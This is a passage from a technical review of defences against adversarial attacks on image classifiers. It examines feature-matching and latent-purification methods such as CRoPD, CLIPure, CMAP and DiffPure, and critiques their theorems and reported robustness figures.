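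Zhao and colleagues show how an extractor can cause this. Their source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with the label 1 above −½. Their target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with the label 1 below 1½. A single rule that assigns the label 1 between −½ and 1½ is right for both, so λ is 0. The extractor then adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs, which spreads both evenly between 0 and 1. The two distributions now match perfectly, but their labels are reversed, so λ rises to 1. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) also warns that a labelling rule shared by the inputs need not hold for the latents.

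Unlabelled data cannot always prevent this. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives an example in which each input is two numbers and the feature extractor can keep either one. Both choices give zero error on the source and match the two distributions perfectly, but only one gives the right labels on the target. There is also some evidence that the problem occurs in trained networks. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier finding that the lowest achievable joint error on source and target was much higher with features trained to match than with features from an ordinary pre-trained network.

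Zhao and colleagues also trained digit classifiers to match features across datasets. Accuracy on the target dataset rose within the first ten iterations, then gradually fell as training continued. They attribute the fall to differences between the datasets in how common each digit was. An attack on a fixed set of pictures doesn't change how common each class is, so this result is weak evidence against matching clean and attacked latents.

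A defender also has an advantage over someone doing ordinary domain adaptation, because each attacked training picture inherits the known label of its clean original. The defender can therefore estimate λ by training one classifier on labelled latents from both clean and attacked pictures. *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (2021) uses these labels to reduce the classification loss on attacked pictures as well as the difference between domains. A swap would make the classification loss very large. *DART* (2024), which deals with attacks on a target domain without labels, tries to control all three terms of a similar bound and reports that this typically works better than controlling only two.

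### Matching each picture with its own clean version

A pairwise match rules out the swap without using labels. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a purifier called CRoPD. CRoPD is an autoencoder, with encoder f and decoder g, placed in front of a large pre-trained image network called the foundation model. The autoencoder rebuilds the image, then the foundation model and a final linear layer classify it.

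They train the autoencoder with a contrastive loss, which rewards an encoder for keeping the latents of related pictures close together and those of unrelated pictures apart. Let s₀ be the cosine similarity between the latents of a picture and its attacked version, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Let s₁, …, sₘ be the similarities between the clean latent and m "negatives", the clean and attacked latents of other pictures. The loss is

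−log [ exp(s₀/τ) / (exp(s₀/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₘ/τ)) ]

where the temperature τ (tau) sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is small when the attacked latent is much closer to its own clean latent than the negatives are. A swap makes it large, and an extractor that always returns the same latent scores ln(m + 1), no better than guessing which latent belongs to the picture.

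Theorem 1 in the paper connects this loss, written ℓ for its average over pictures, to classification. It assumes that the classification loss changes by at most C times the distance that a latent moves. Then

adversarial loss − clean loss ≤ C · √(2 − 2τ(ln(m + 1) − ℓ))

By assumption, the difference in loss is at most C times the average distance between f(a(x)) and f(x). For two latents of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2s₀, so the average distance is short when the average similarity s₀ is high. The rest of the proof uses the contrastive loss formula to show that s₀ must be high on average when ℓ is low.

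The proof needs two conditions missing from the theorem. First, the latents must have length 1. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so latents of lengths 1 and 10 can have a similarity of 1 and still be 9 apart. Second, the similarities s₀, …, sₘ must not be negative on average, because the proof relies on the logarithm of the sum in the denominator averaging at least ln(m + 1).

When the second condition doesn't hold, the bound can fail with only two pictures. Suppose their clean latents point in opposite directions and the attack rotates both by 90 degrees the same way. Each picture then has two negatives, with similarities of −1 and 0. At τ = 1, the latents move by 1.41, which exceeds the square-root bound of 1.24. With many pictures the error is small. If clean and attacked latents have the same mean, the similarities average at least −1/(m + 1), and adding 2/(m + 1) under the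 square root makes the bound hold.

Even the repaired bound can be loose. The contrastive loss is never negative, so with 128 pictures (254 negatives) and a temperature of 0.1, the square root in the bound is at least 0.94, while two latents of length 1 can be at most 2 apart.

The theorem also has a simpler version, in which the difference in classification loss is at most a constant times ℓ, but this step is described as informal in the proof. The main text's formula for the contrastive loss also omits exp(s₀/τ) from the denominator, while the proof includes it. Without that term, the contrastive loss can be negative, and the simpler bound would then put the adversarial loss below the clean loss, which is impossible because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged.

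Liu and colleagues also argue that good reconstruction isn't enough for correct classification. Their Proposition 1 uses an autoencoder that returns its input unchanged, so it reconstructs clean pictures perfectly and attacked ones with an error no larger than the attack. Its reconstruction loss is therefore small in both cases. They then construct a classifier that labels each clean picture correctly but everything else near it incorrectly, which makes the adversarial loss arbitrarily large.

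The example proves the paper's claim about reconstruction, but it doesn't support the contrastive loss. Its latents are the images themselves, so each adversarial image's latent is very close to that of its clean image, and the contrastive loss can also be small. The classifier fails because its output changes abruptly, which the constant C in Theorem 1 rules out.

An appendix to the paper shows that the Wasserstein-1 distance between pooled clean and attacked latents never exceeds the mean paired displacement, the average distance between f(a(x)) and f(x). The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average movement over all transport plans, and moving each clean latent to its own attacked version is one such plan. Another plan may move latents less by pairing those from different pictures. The conditional Wasserstein distance lies between the two because its plans can pair different pictures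 only within a class. The table gives all three for the examples above.

| Example | Overall W₁ | Conditional W₁ | Mean paired displacement | Accuracy, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap between classes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 100% → 0% |
| Exchange of −0.9 and −1.1 among the cats, with trucks unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 100% → 100% |
| Latents move from −1 and +1 to −2 and +2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% → 100% |
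| Same latent for every picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% → 50% |

### How well CRoPD works

CRoPD's training needs no access to the foundation model. The autoencoder learns to minimise its reconstruction error on clean pictures plus a weight w times the contrastive loss on attacked ones. A single-step attack produces the attacked pictures during training. Liu and colleagues then freeze the autoencoder and train the linear layer on labelled clean pictures. For two of the datasets below, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, they also fine-tune the foundation model on clean pictures first.

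They tested the whole system with PGD, using gradients through every part, and in some cases with AutoAttack. The attack budget was 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImagenetTe, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. CIFAR-2 is only the aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, and SVHN is photographs of house numbers. "Adversarial reconstruction" is a rival autoencoder that learns to rebuild pictures well under attack. All figures are percentage accuracies.

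| Dataset | Clean, no purifier | Clean, CRoPD | 20-step PGD, no purifier | 20-step PGD, adversarial reconstruction | 20-step PGD, CRoPD | AutoAttack, CRoPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 99.54 | 96.66 | 19.14 | 36.22 | 80.28 | 90.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.56 | 79.31 | 1.19 | 7.73 | 40.31 | 66.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.11 | 80.14 | 4.39 | 47.86 | 56.59 | 18.25 |
| SVHN | 99.85 | 99.78 | 30.33 | 43.32 | 95.22 | – |
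| ImagenetTe | 96.89 | 83.84 | 21.57 | 53.69 | 54.80 | 60.68 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 67.20 | 65.84 | 7.13 | 16.64 | 18.73 | – |

Under 20-step PGD, CRoPD was more accurate than adversarial reconstruction on every dataset, although its lead on ImagenetTe was within the margin of error. With 10 steps, an off-the-shelf autoencoder did slightly better than CRoPD on ImagenetTe, at 59.91% against 58.15%. Increasing the weight w of the contrastive loss raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-2 from 34.65% at w = 0.1 to 77.42% at w = 1 and 80.28% at w = 10.

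The absolute figures are less reliable. AutoAttack combines several attacks, so it should normally lower accuracy more than PGD does, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 66.05% under AutoAttack and 40.31% under PGD. One of the attacks probably didn't work properly. Randomness in the purifier can also cause such a result, but CRoPD's autoencoder is deterministic. Increasing the PGD steps from 10 to 20 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47.99% to 40.31%, and more steps might lower it further.

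A robust system has to withstand both attacks, so the lower accuracy is the better guide. On CIFAR-100 that is 18.25%, below the 23.54% that adversarial reconstruction achieves under AutoAttack. The SVHN result is also doubtful, because the attack left even the undefended network with 30.33% accuracy.

CRoPD doesn't replace full adversarial training where the defender has the resources for it. On CIFAR-2, adversarial training of the whole foundation model reached about 95% accuracy under PGD, while CRoPD reached 87.03% when the linear layer also trained on attacked pictures. But CRoPD took only about 8 hours to train on CIFAR-100, compared with 19.6 for the whole model. On CIFAR-10, it lowers clean accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

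CRoPD also depends on the amount and quality of its training pictures. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, its accuracy under 20-step PGD fell to 8.43%. Liu and colleagues also trained the autoencoder on eight sets of generated pictures and found that better pictures went with higher robust accuracy. The results form two clusters, four between 26% and 32% and four below 10%, which looks more like a threshold than the linear relationship they report.

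These experiments support the contrastive loss as a training method more than they support the theorem. Liu and colleagues compute the loss on a 128-number summary of each latent, but the decoder uses the full latent, so a small loss doesn't guarantee that the full latent moved only slightly. Their tables don't include how far the latents moved, so it's unclear whether a closer pairwise match caused the gain in accuracy.

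## Can purification work when the latents differ at first?

A purifier can repair an attacked latent that differs from clean ones if the difference shows what to undo. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CLIPure* that a larger difference makes purification easier, so they look for a feature extractor whose latents for clean and attacked pictures are easy to tell apart, rather than one whose latents match.

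Their purifier performs latent correction, which leaves the extractor unchanged and moves the latent afterwards. The extractor comes from CLIP, a pair of encoders trained on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture's latent points in a similar direction to its caption's. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its latent with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck", and picks the phrase with the highest cosine similarity. Without a defence, CLIP is as vulnerable to adversarial images as other classifiers.

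### A lower bound on "purification risk"

Zhang and colleagues model an attack as a random process that turns a clean picture x into an attacked one xₐ. The process drifts in the direction that raises the classifier's loss and adds a little random noise. Purification runs backwards, from xₐ to a purified picture x̂. They define the purification risk R as the KL divergence of the backward process from the forward one, so it is zero only if the purifier retraces the attack perfectly. Their main result is

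R ≥ ½ σ²Δt · (average of ‖∇ log p(xₐ)‖²) − KL(Q ‖ P)

P and Q are the clean and attacked distributions of either pictures or latents, and p is the density of P. The noise has variance σ²Δt. The gradient term is small if the clean density changes gradually around the attacked pictures. The last term lowers the bound as the two distributions move apart, so Zhang and colleagues prefer a space where the attack is easy to see.

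The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the bound is correct. A lower bound limits how small the risk can be, so reducing the bound doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. If the gradient term is 1 and the divergence is 4, for example, the bound is R ≥ −3. R is a KL divergence and can't be negative, so it satisfies this bound whether the true risk is 0.1 or 100.

The proof also has a sign error. It compares the pairs (x̂, xₐ) that the purifier produces with the pairs (x, xₐ) that the attack produces. With q as the density of Q, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities splits into two terms:

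log [ p(x̂ | xₐ) / p(xₐ | x) ] + log [ q(xₐ) / p(x) ]

The published proof subtracts the right-hand term when it should add it. It also evaluates the clean density p at the adversarial image, but comparing the pairs requires evaluating p at the purified image. With both errors corrected, the term becomes the average of log q(xₐ) − log p(x̂), which falls as the purified images become more probable under the clean distribution.

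The data-processing inequality gives a valid lower bound more directly. Dropping xₐ from each pair cannot increase the divergence, so

R ≥ KL(distribution of purified pictures ‖ distribution of clean pictures)

A low risk therefore requires purified and clean pictures to have similar distributions, whatever the attacked pictures looked like before.

### Which space shows the attack most clearly?

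To compare spaces, Zhang and colleagues used AutoAttack to attack the CLIP classifier on 512 ImageNet pictures. They estimated the log-likelihood of each clean and attacked picture with four methods, then plotted histograms and reported a KL divergence for each method. The conference version of their paper gives the values.

| Space | How they estimated the likelihood | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
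| Pixels | EDM, a diffusion model | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Latents of an encoder trained only on pictures | The autoencoder of Stable Diffusion | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| CLIP latents | Cosine similarity to a text without a class name | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| CLIP latents | DiffusionPrior, a diffusion model for CLIP latents | 1.9 × 10⁻³ |

The estimated divergence between clean and adversarial images is about 1,000 times as large in CLIP's latents as in pixels by one method, and 4,400 times as large by the other. But CLIP computes its latents from the pixels, so by the data-processing inequality the true divergence between latents cannot exceed the true divergence between images. The ranking must therefore reflect how well each likelihood model detects the attack. The choice of attack also favours CLIP, because the attack is designed to change CLIP's latents while barely changing the pixels.

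The values are implausibly small for divergences between latents. By Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), the largest implies a total variation of at most 0.031. With equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, the best possible test would then tell clean from attacked correctly only 51.5% of the time. Yet in another plot of 30 CIFAR-10 pictures, the clean and attacked CLIP latents form separate clusters. At most, the table ranks the four likelihood models.

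### How CLIPure changes a latent

CLIPure needs no training. It takes a latent z and repeats these steps ten times:

1. Split z into its length r and its direction u, a vector of length 1.
2. Estimate log p(z), the log-likelihood of z as a clean latent.
3. Compute how log p(z) changes with u, and move u in the direction that increases it, with a step size of 30.
4. Multiply the new direction by r to get the new z.

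CLIP then classifies the final latent as usual. Separating direction from length matters because cosine similarity ignores length. When Zhang and colleagues updated whole latents instead of only their directions, they found it hard to get above 10% robust accuracy on ImageNet, even against their original, weaker attack.

The two variants differ only in step 2. CLIPure-Diff uses DiffusionPrior, the part of the image generator DALL-E 2 that produces CLIP image latents from text. It adds random noise to z and uses the network to predict that noise, given the text "a photo of a.", which contains no class name. The estimate of log p(z) is the negative squared prediction error, because the network predicts noise better around latents like those in its training data.

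CLIPure-Cos replaces the network with a single cosine similarity. If b is the latent of the text "a photo of a.", then log p(z) = cos(z, b), up to a constant factor. As a result, it takes only 1.14 times as long as CLIP alone, compared with about 28 times for CLIPure-Diff and about 6,200 times for DiffPure.

### The corrected results

The original evaluation reported 91.1% robust accuracy for CLIPure-Cos on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. That figure no longer stands because the attacker's gradients were incomplete, as Zhang and colleagues explain in a later appendix. Each purification step uses a gradient, so an attacker who accounts for the purifier has to differentiate that gradient. A setting in their code left out this second derivative, so the attack could not compute how changing the image would affect the purified latent.

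They repeated the test with Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, on up to 512 images from each of 13 datasets, again with a budget of 8/255.

| System | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, Square Attack | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without a defence | 95.70% | 4.10% | 73.48% | 3.61% |
| CLIPure-Cos | 95.51% | 3.71% | 73.45% | 3.56% |
| CLIPure-Diff | 93.95% | 74.61% | 71.14% | 59.89% |

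CLIPure-Cos is no better than having no defence. The appendix also gives 3.32% for it on CIFAR-10. CLIPure-Diff withstands Square Attack much better, but it draws random noise, which makes the loss fluctuate and may mislead a random search like this one. Its accuracy fell to 0.1% under Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), where the purifier runs normally and the attacker replaces its gradient with a simple approximation. Zhang and colleagues don't name the dataset for this result.

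The appendix is inconsistent about CLIPure-Diff. Its summary still describes the method as robust, and one table lists 94.6% for it under BPDA on CIFAR-10. The 0.1% comes from the re-evaluation and is the figure to use until someone repeats the test. The appendix also compares CLIPure with two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, but it lists the same clean accuracies for them as for CLIPure-Cos on all 13 datasets, so those rows probably contain a mistake.

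The failure of CLIPure-Cos has a geometric explanation. The gradient of cos(z, b) is

(1/‖z‖) · ( b/‖b‖ − cos(z, b) · z/‖z‖ )

and is always perpendicular to z. With a step size of 30, each update turns the latent so far that it overshoots b, and the next update turns it back. Suppose z starts at an angle of 80 degrees to b. One step takes it to 8 degrees on the other side of b, and another returns it to 69 degrees on the original side. After ten steps it is at 58 degrees, still on the original side. Zhang and colleagues describe this oscillation as the reason that clean accuracy survives such large steps.

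Smaller steps wouldn't solve the problem. The gradient is a combination of z and b, so the purified latent is too, however many steps the purifier takes. If b is about equally similar to every class name, adding a multiple of it raises all the class scores by similar amounts, and in Zhang and colleagues' plot, b is at the centre of the class texts. The class with the highest score then stays the same, so an attacked cat image that CLIP labels "truck" keeps that label. The measured divergence was about 1,000 times larger for CLIPure-Cos than in pixel space, but the correction couldn't make use of that difference.

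### Searching for a clean picture that looks like the attacked one

*Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* also starts from a difference between clean and attacked data. Its method, CMAP, searches for a latent that generates a picture close to the attacked one. The latent is random noise w, which a consistency model G turns into a picture in one step.

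A theorem in the paper supports the claim that clean and attacked pictures have different latents. It assumes that clean data are normally distributed with standard deviation s in every direction. Under this assumption, tracing a clean picture and its attacked version back to noise along the generator's path gives latents that differ by random variation plus an average shift of (1 − c) · δ, where δ is the attacker's change and c is the average of t/(s² + t²) over the noise levels t.

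The path follows a deterministic equation, which has an exact solution for normally distributed data. If T is the highest noise level, the attacked latent minus the clean one is

√(1 + T²/s²) · δ

so there is no random part, and the shift is zero only if the attacker changed nothing. The spread of the clean latents grows by the same factor, so the attacked picture is as many standard deviations from the clean one as it was in pixels. The paper's conclusion that the latents differ is correct, but tracing a picture back to noise makes the attack neither more nor less visible.

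CMAP therefore adds a constraint. For each test picture it starts with several random latents w₁, …, w_K and adjusts them together to minimise

average over i of [ ‖G(wᵢ) − a(x)‖₁ − α · SSIM(G(wᵢ), a(x)) ] + β · ( ‖m‖² + ‖v − 80‖² )

The bracketed term rewards pictures that resemble the attacked one in colour values and in structural similarity (SSIM). The vectors m and v hold the mean and standard deviation of the K latents in each coordinate. The generator was built to start from normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 80, so the last term penalises latents that stray from that distribution. After 200 steps on CIFAR-10, the classifier labels the K resulting pictures, and the method takes the most common label as its prediction.

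The constraint does not distinguish between classes, because clean cats and clean trucks both come from the same normal noise, so all the information about the class comes from the resemblance to the attacked picture. This can work because an attacked cat still looks like a cat, while the attacker's small pattern is hard for the generator to reproduce. In the paper, running too many steps without the constraint eventually reproduced the attack as well.

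The paper also proves that the generated picture's distance from the clean picture is at most its distance from the attacked picture plus a constant for the size of the attack. This bound is the triangle inequality. An exact copy of the attacked picture would also satisfy it, so the bound doesn't prove that purification removed any of the attack.

The evidence for a visible difference comes from histograms of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two samples differ. A diffusion model estimated the gradient of the log-density for each picture as increasing amounts of noise were added, and the average of these gradients served as the picture's features. MMD was computed on these features between 500 clean reference pictures and other clean pictures, generated ones and attacked ones. The generated pictures were about as close to the reference set as the other clean pictures were,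 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacked pictures were much farther away.

These histograms show that the generator is a suitable target for the correction, but not that the correction reaches it, because the pictures were generated from random noise rather than from purified attacks. A histogram of purified pictures, separated by class, would test this more directly.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, CMAP reached 74.60% accuracy under PGD with EOT, compared with 48.27% for DiffPure. Under AutoAttack, CMAP reached 78.67% and DiffPure 64.93%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, CMAP reached 39.87% under PGD, compared with 28.57% for DiffPure. Its clean accuracy there was 61.93%, about 17 points below that of the same classifier without a purifier. When the Euclidean length of the change was limited to 0.5 instead, CMAP still led on the ImageNet subset under PGD,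 with 54.67% against 51.06% for the next best purifier, but on CIFAR-10 its 84.00% was slightly below the best purifier's 85.83%.

CLIPure gives reason to treat these figures with caution. CMAP also runs a long optimisation at test time, and the paper counts it as an advantage that ordinary gradient attacks cannot easily reach the latents. Its tests used substitute gradients from a simulated denoising process. The paper also proposes an attack tailored to CMAP, which starts from the purifier's latents for a clean image and changes them to increase the classification loss. It reports that CMAP stays strongly robust to this attack. But the attack doesn't differentiate through the 200 purification steps, so a full adaptive attack would probably lower the 74.60% figure.

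### Learning the correction directly

A purifier can also learn a map from attacked latents to clean ones. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) does this for factory inspection, where a detector sees a few pictures of normal products and must find defective ones. A fixed network, DINOv2, turns each picture into 1,024 latents, one for each small square. The detector measures how far each latent is from the nearest latent in the normal pictures, and large distances indicate a defect.

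An attacker can make normal squares of a picture look unusual and defective ones look normal. Khan and Krawczyk measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a random defective picture gets a higher score than a random normal one, so 50% is guessing. When the detector had four normal pictures to learn from, the PGD attack reduced AUROC from 97.5% to 25.8% on MVTec-AD, a standard set of product photographs, so normal pictures usually scored higher than defective ones.

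Their purifier is a small network that adds a correction to the latent:

g(z) = z + V₂ · max(0, V₁z + c₁) + c₂

V₂ and c₂ are zero at the start, so an untrained purifier changes nothing. If z is the latent of a clean square and z′ the latent after an attack or added noise, training minimises

average of ‖g(z′) − z‖² + average of ‖g(z) − z‖²

The purifier thus learns to restore changed latents and leave clean ones alone. The loss requires attacked and clean latents to match pairwise only after the correction. Some difference beforehand is necessary, because if an attacked latent z′ coincides with the clean latent of another square, one part of the loss requires g to move it and the other requires g to leave it in place.

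With the purifier alone, AUROC under PGD rose to 78.4%. Adding a step that shifts the image by a few pixels and combines the scores lowered this to 76.2% but made defect localization more accurate. An adaptive attack on the combined system reduced AUROC to 67.1%, and to 55.4% on another dataset, MPDD, which is little better than guessing. These attacks used a second network to approximate the distance to the nearest normal latent, so a more exact attack could reduce AUROC further.

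All the purifier's training pairs come from normal pictures, because the detector has no defective ones. The purifier therefore learns to move latents towards normal. The latent of an attacked defect has to move away from normal, and the training pairs include no examples of that correction.

### What noise does to the match

Diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure reduce the difference before they correct anything. Nie, Guo and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, prove that this always works in the sense of KL divergence. Let Pₜ and Qₜ be the clean and attacked distributions after noise has acted for time t. Then

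d/dt KL(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ) ≤ 0

and the derivative is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

*LoRID* (2024) gives a short proof for noise added in separate steps. The pair (xₜ, xₜ₊₁) consists of a picture before and after one step. The step adds noise in the same way to clean and attacked pictures, so the divergence between the clean and attacked pairs is simply KL(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ). Calculating the same divergence from the noisier picture backwards gives

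KL(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ) = KL(Pₜ₊₁ ‖ Qₜ₊₁) + D

where D is the average divergence between the two ways of undoing the step, one for clean pictures and one for attacked ones. D is never negative, so noise cannot increase the divergence between the distributions.

The identity also explains why a denoiser that followed the attacked distribution would bring the attack back. DiffPure's denoiser was trained only on clean images. By the data-processing inequality, an ideal denoiser of this kind leaves the output distributions for clean and attacked images no farther apart than Pₜ and Qₜ were.

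However, noise also makes different classes overlap more. Suppose the latents of clean cats follow N(2, 1), an attack moves them to N(1, 1), and clean trucks follow N(−2, 1). The classifier labels positive values "cat". Adding noise of variance 3 leaves the means in place and increases every variance from 1 to 4. The divergence between clean and attacked cats falls from 0.5 to 0.125, but the error rate on attacked cats rises from 15.9% to 30.9%.

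| Variance of added noise | KL, clean and attacked cats | Error on clean cats | Error on attacked cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 15 | 0.031 | 30.9% | 40.1% |

Even the gap between the two error rates grows at first, from 13.6 points without noise to 16.1 points at variance 1, while the divergence halves. A denoiser that replaces each noisy value with the average of the clean latents that could have produced it doesn't help, because by symmetry it never moves a value across zero if the two classes are equally common.

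A single number exaggerates the cost. A picture repeats its content across thousands of pixels, so much of it can survive noise that hides a small attack, and DiffPure keeps about 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. But Nie and colleagues describe the same trade-off and choose an intermediate amount of noise. They also bound the distance from the purified picture to the clean one, with high probability:

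‖g(a(x)) − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

Here γ (gamma) grows with the amount of noise, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The bound is smallest without noise, when the purifier returns the attacked picture unchanged. It never guarantees that the purified picture is closer to the clean one than the attacked picture was. *ADBM* (2024) criticises DiffPure for lacking a strong guarantee and trains the reverse process to turn noised attacked pictures into clean ones. Its bound shrinks to zero with the training loss, so the guarantee depends on attacks being like those in training.

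### Matching before and after correction

A purifier and the extractor in front of it together form a longer extractor, x → g(f(x)). The argument for matching applies to the output of this whole chain. If Pₖ and Qₖ are the clean and attacked latents of class k, the class-by-class bound from the previous section becomes

|error under attack − clean error| ≤ Σₖ πₖ · TV(g#Pₖ, g#Qₖ)

where g#Pₖ and g#Qₖ are the distributions after correction. The bound places no condition on the latents before it. With latent correction, the match that protects accuracy is therefore the one after g.

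Before correction, some differences are necessary. Take two classes, k and j. For any purifier and classifier,

error on attacked images of k + error on clean images of j ≥ 1 − TV(Qₖ, Pⱼ)

To see why, let A be the set of latents that the purifier and classifier together label k. The error on attacked images of class k is 1 − Qₖ(A), and the error on clean images of class j is at least Pⱼ(A). These two errors sum to at least 1 − [Qₖ(A) − Pⱼ(A)], and the bracketed difference is at most the total variation distance between Qₖ and Pⱼ.

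In the noise example, the total variation between attacked cats and clean trucks is 0.866, so these two errors must add up to at least 13.4%. Adding noise of variance 3 lowers the total variation to 0.547 and raises this minimum to 45.3%. The noise made attacked cats more like both clean cats and clean trucks.

For the same reason, the attacked latents of two classes must also differ from each other. If an attack gives every picture the latent 5, and no clean picture has that latent, then clean and attacked pictures are perfectly distinguishable, but the purifier cannot recover which pictures were of cats. The divergence in the CLIPure bound pools all classes, so it would be infinite here and count in favour of purification even though purification cannot work.

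A difference between clean and attacked latents helps purification only if it shows which way the attack moved the latent. Suppose the attack moves cats from N(2, 1) to N(1, 1) and trucks from N(−2, 1) to N(−1, 1). Suppose the extractor also outputs a second number, which is 0 for clean pictures, 1 for attacked cats and −1 for attacked trucks. Clean and attacked latents then don't overlap at all, but the purifier can restore every latent exactly by adding the second number to the first. The error on attacked pictures falls from 15.9% to 2.3%, the same as on clean pictures. If the second number were 1 for every attacked picture, the purifier could detect the attack but not its direction, and the average error on attacked pictures could not fall below 15.9%.

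An adaptive attacker will try to remove any difference that the purifier uses. Zhang and colleagues measured their divergences on attacks that targeted only CLIP and were not designed to evade CLIPure. An attacker who knows the purifier can look for changes to a cat image that put its latent among those of clean trucks. If the attacker succeeds, no correction of the latent can restore the cat without mislabelling some of the trucks, and the defender has to change the extractor.

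## How is a feature extractor trained to ignore adversarial changes?

A defender who changes the extractor usually adds a penalty to ordinary training and minimises

task loss + w · (mismatch between clean and attacked latents)

where the weight w sets how much the match counts. The task loss is necessary because an extractor that returns the same latent for every picture has no mismatch at all. Methods differ mainly in the mismatch term. Early ones compared the pooled latents of all classes, and later ones brought in class labels. Many current ones compare each attacked picture with its own clean version.

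### Matching means and covariances

*Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2018) starts from a failure of adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM takes a single gradient step that moves every colour value by the full budget, so it needs far less computation than PGD. They trained a network on clean and FGSM pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. With a budget of 0.1, it classified 88.8% of the test pictures correctly under FGSM but only 7.4% under PGD. FGSM pictures always lie at the edge of the budget, so the network was trained on only a small and unrepresentative part of the changes an attacker can make.

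Their remedy, ATDA, treats this as a domain adaptation problem. Its latents are the logits, the k scores (one per class) from which the network computes its probabilities. ATDA adds two terms that compare clean and attacked logits in each batch of training pictures:

mean term = (1/k) · ‖mean of clean − mean of attacked‖₁

covariance term = (1/k²) · ‖C_clean − C_attacked‖₁

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries, and the covariance matrix C records how each pair of scores varies together. The covariance term is a version of CORAL (correlation alignment), a method from domain adaptation.

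Song and colleagues assume that both sets of logits follow normal distributions. A normal distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance matrix, so the two distributions match if the mean and covariance terms are both zero. Distributions that aren't normal may still differ when both terms are zero. For example, if clean latents are −1 or +1 equally often and attacked ones follow N(0, 1), both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, but their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. The logits of a good classifier form a separate cluster for each class, so they resemble the clean latents in this example more than they resemble a normal distribution.

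Exchanging the latents of two equally common classes also leaves both terms at zero. ATDA has two further safeguards against this. The same classifier has to label clean and attacked pictures correctly, and a margin term pulls each latent z towards the centre c_y of its true class and away from the other centres c_j, by averaging

ln(1 + exp(‖z − c_y‖₁ − ‖z − c_j‖₁))

Clean and adversarial images share these centres, so the full method does more than match the two sets of images overall. When Song and colleagues tested the parts separately, the mean and covariance terms produced most of the improvement, while the margin term helped less consistently.

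On Fashion-MNIST, ATDA raised accuracy under PGD from 7.4% to 68.6%, but lowered it under FGSM from 88.8% to 78.2% and on clean images from 90.9% to 85.5%. The terms helped less reliably when the training attack was already strong. Adding them to ten-step PGD training lowered accuracy under PGD on Fashion-MNIST from 76.5% to 75.5%. On SVHN, PGD training failed with or without them. Each network scored 19.6% on both clean and attacked images, the same as always predicting the most common digit.

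### Training against a discriminator

Two distributions can have the same mean and covariance and still differ in many other ways. A more flexible approach trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell whether a latent came from a clean or an adversarial image. At the same time, the extractor learns to produce latents that the discriminator misclassifies.

*Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, from 2021, uses this approach to prepare for attacks that training did not include. Its purifier, ARN, is an encoder and a decoder in front of the classifier. The defender chooses K known attacks, two in most of the experiments, and trains the encoder in two ways at once:

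1. The discriminator learns to name the attack behind each latent, and the encoder learns to make it give every attack the same probability. This should remove whatever is peculiar to one attack.
2. A normalisation term pulls the latents of every attack towards one fixed normal distribution N. If Qᵢ is the distribution of latents under attack i, the term is (1/K) · Σᵢ KL(Qᵢ ‖ N).

The normalisation is used because the known attacks may resemble each other. Making the latents of two PGD attacks indistinguishable is little evidence that the extractor will ignore an attack that bends the picture instead of changing its colours. With a fixed target, the latents of a new attack may land in the same region as the others, where the decoder can handle them. This is not guaranteed, since the term includes only the training attacks. There is some evidence for it, though, because leaving out the normalisation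 clearly reduced ARN's accuracy under an attack that bends the picture.

The discriminator distinguishes attacks from each other, not attacked pictures from clean ones. Clean pictures enter the training through the decoder, which learns to rebuild the clean picture from the attacked one's latent. The latents of attacked pictures can therefore still differ from those of clean pictures, as long as the decoder removes the difference.

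### Adding class labels

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, compare clean and attacked latents directly. Their discriminator D should return 1 for a clean latent and 0 for an attacked one, and it learns by minimising

average of (D(f(x)) − 1)² + average of D(f(a(x)))²

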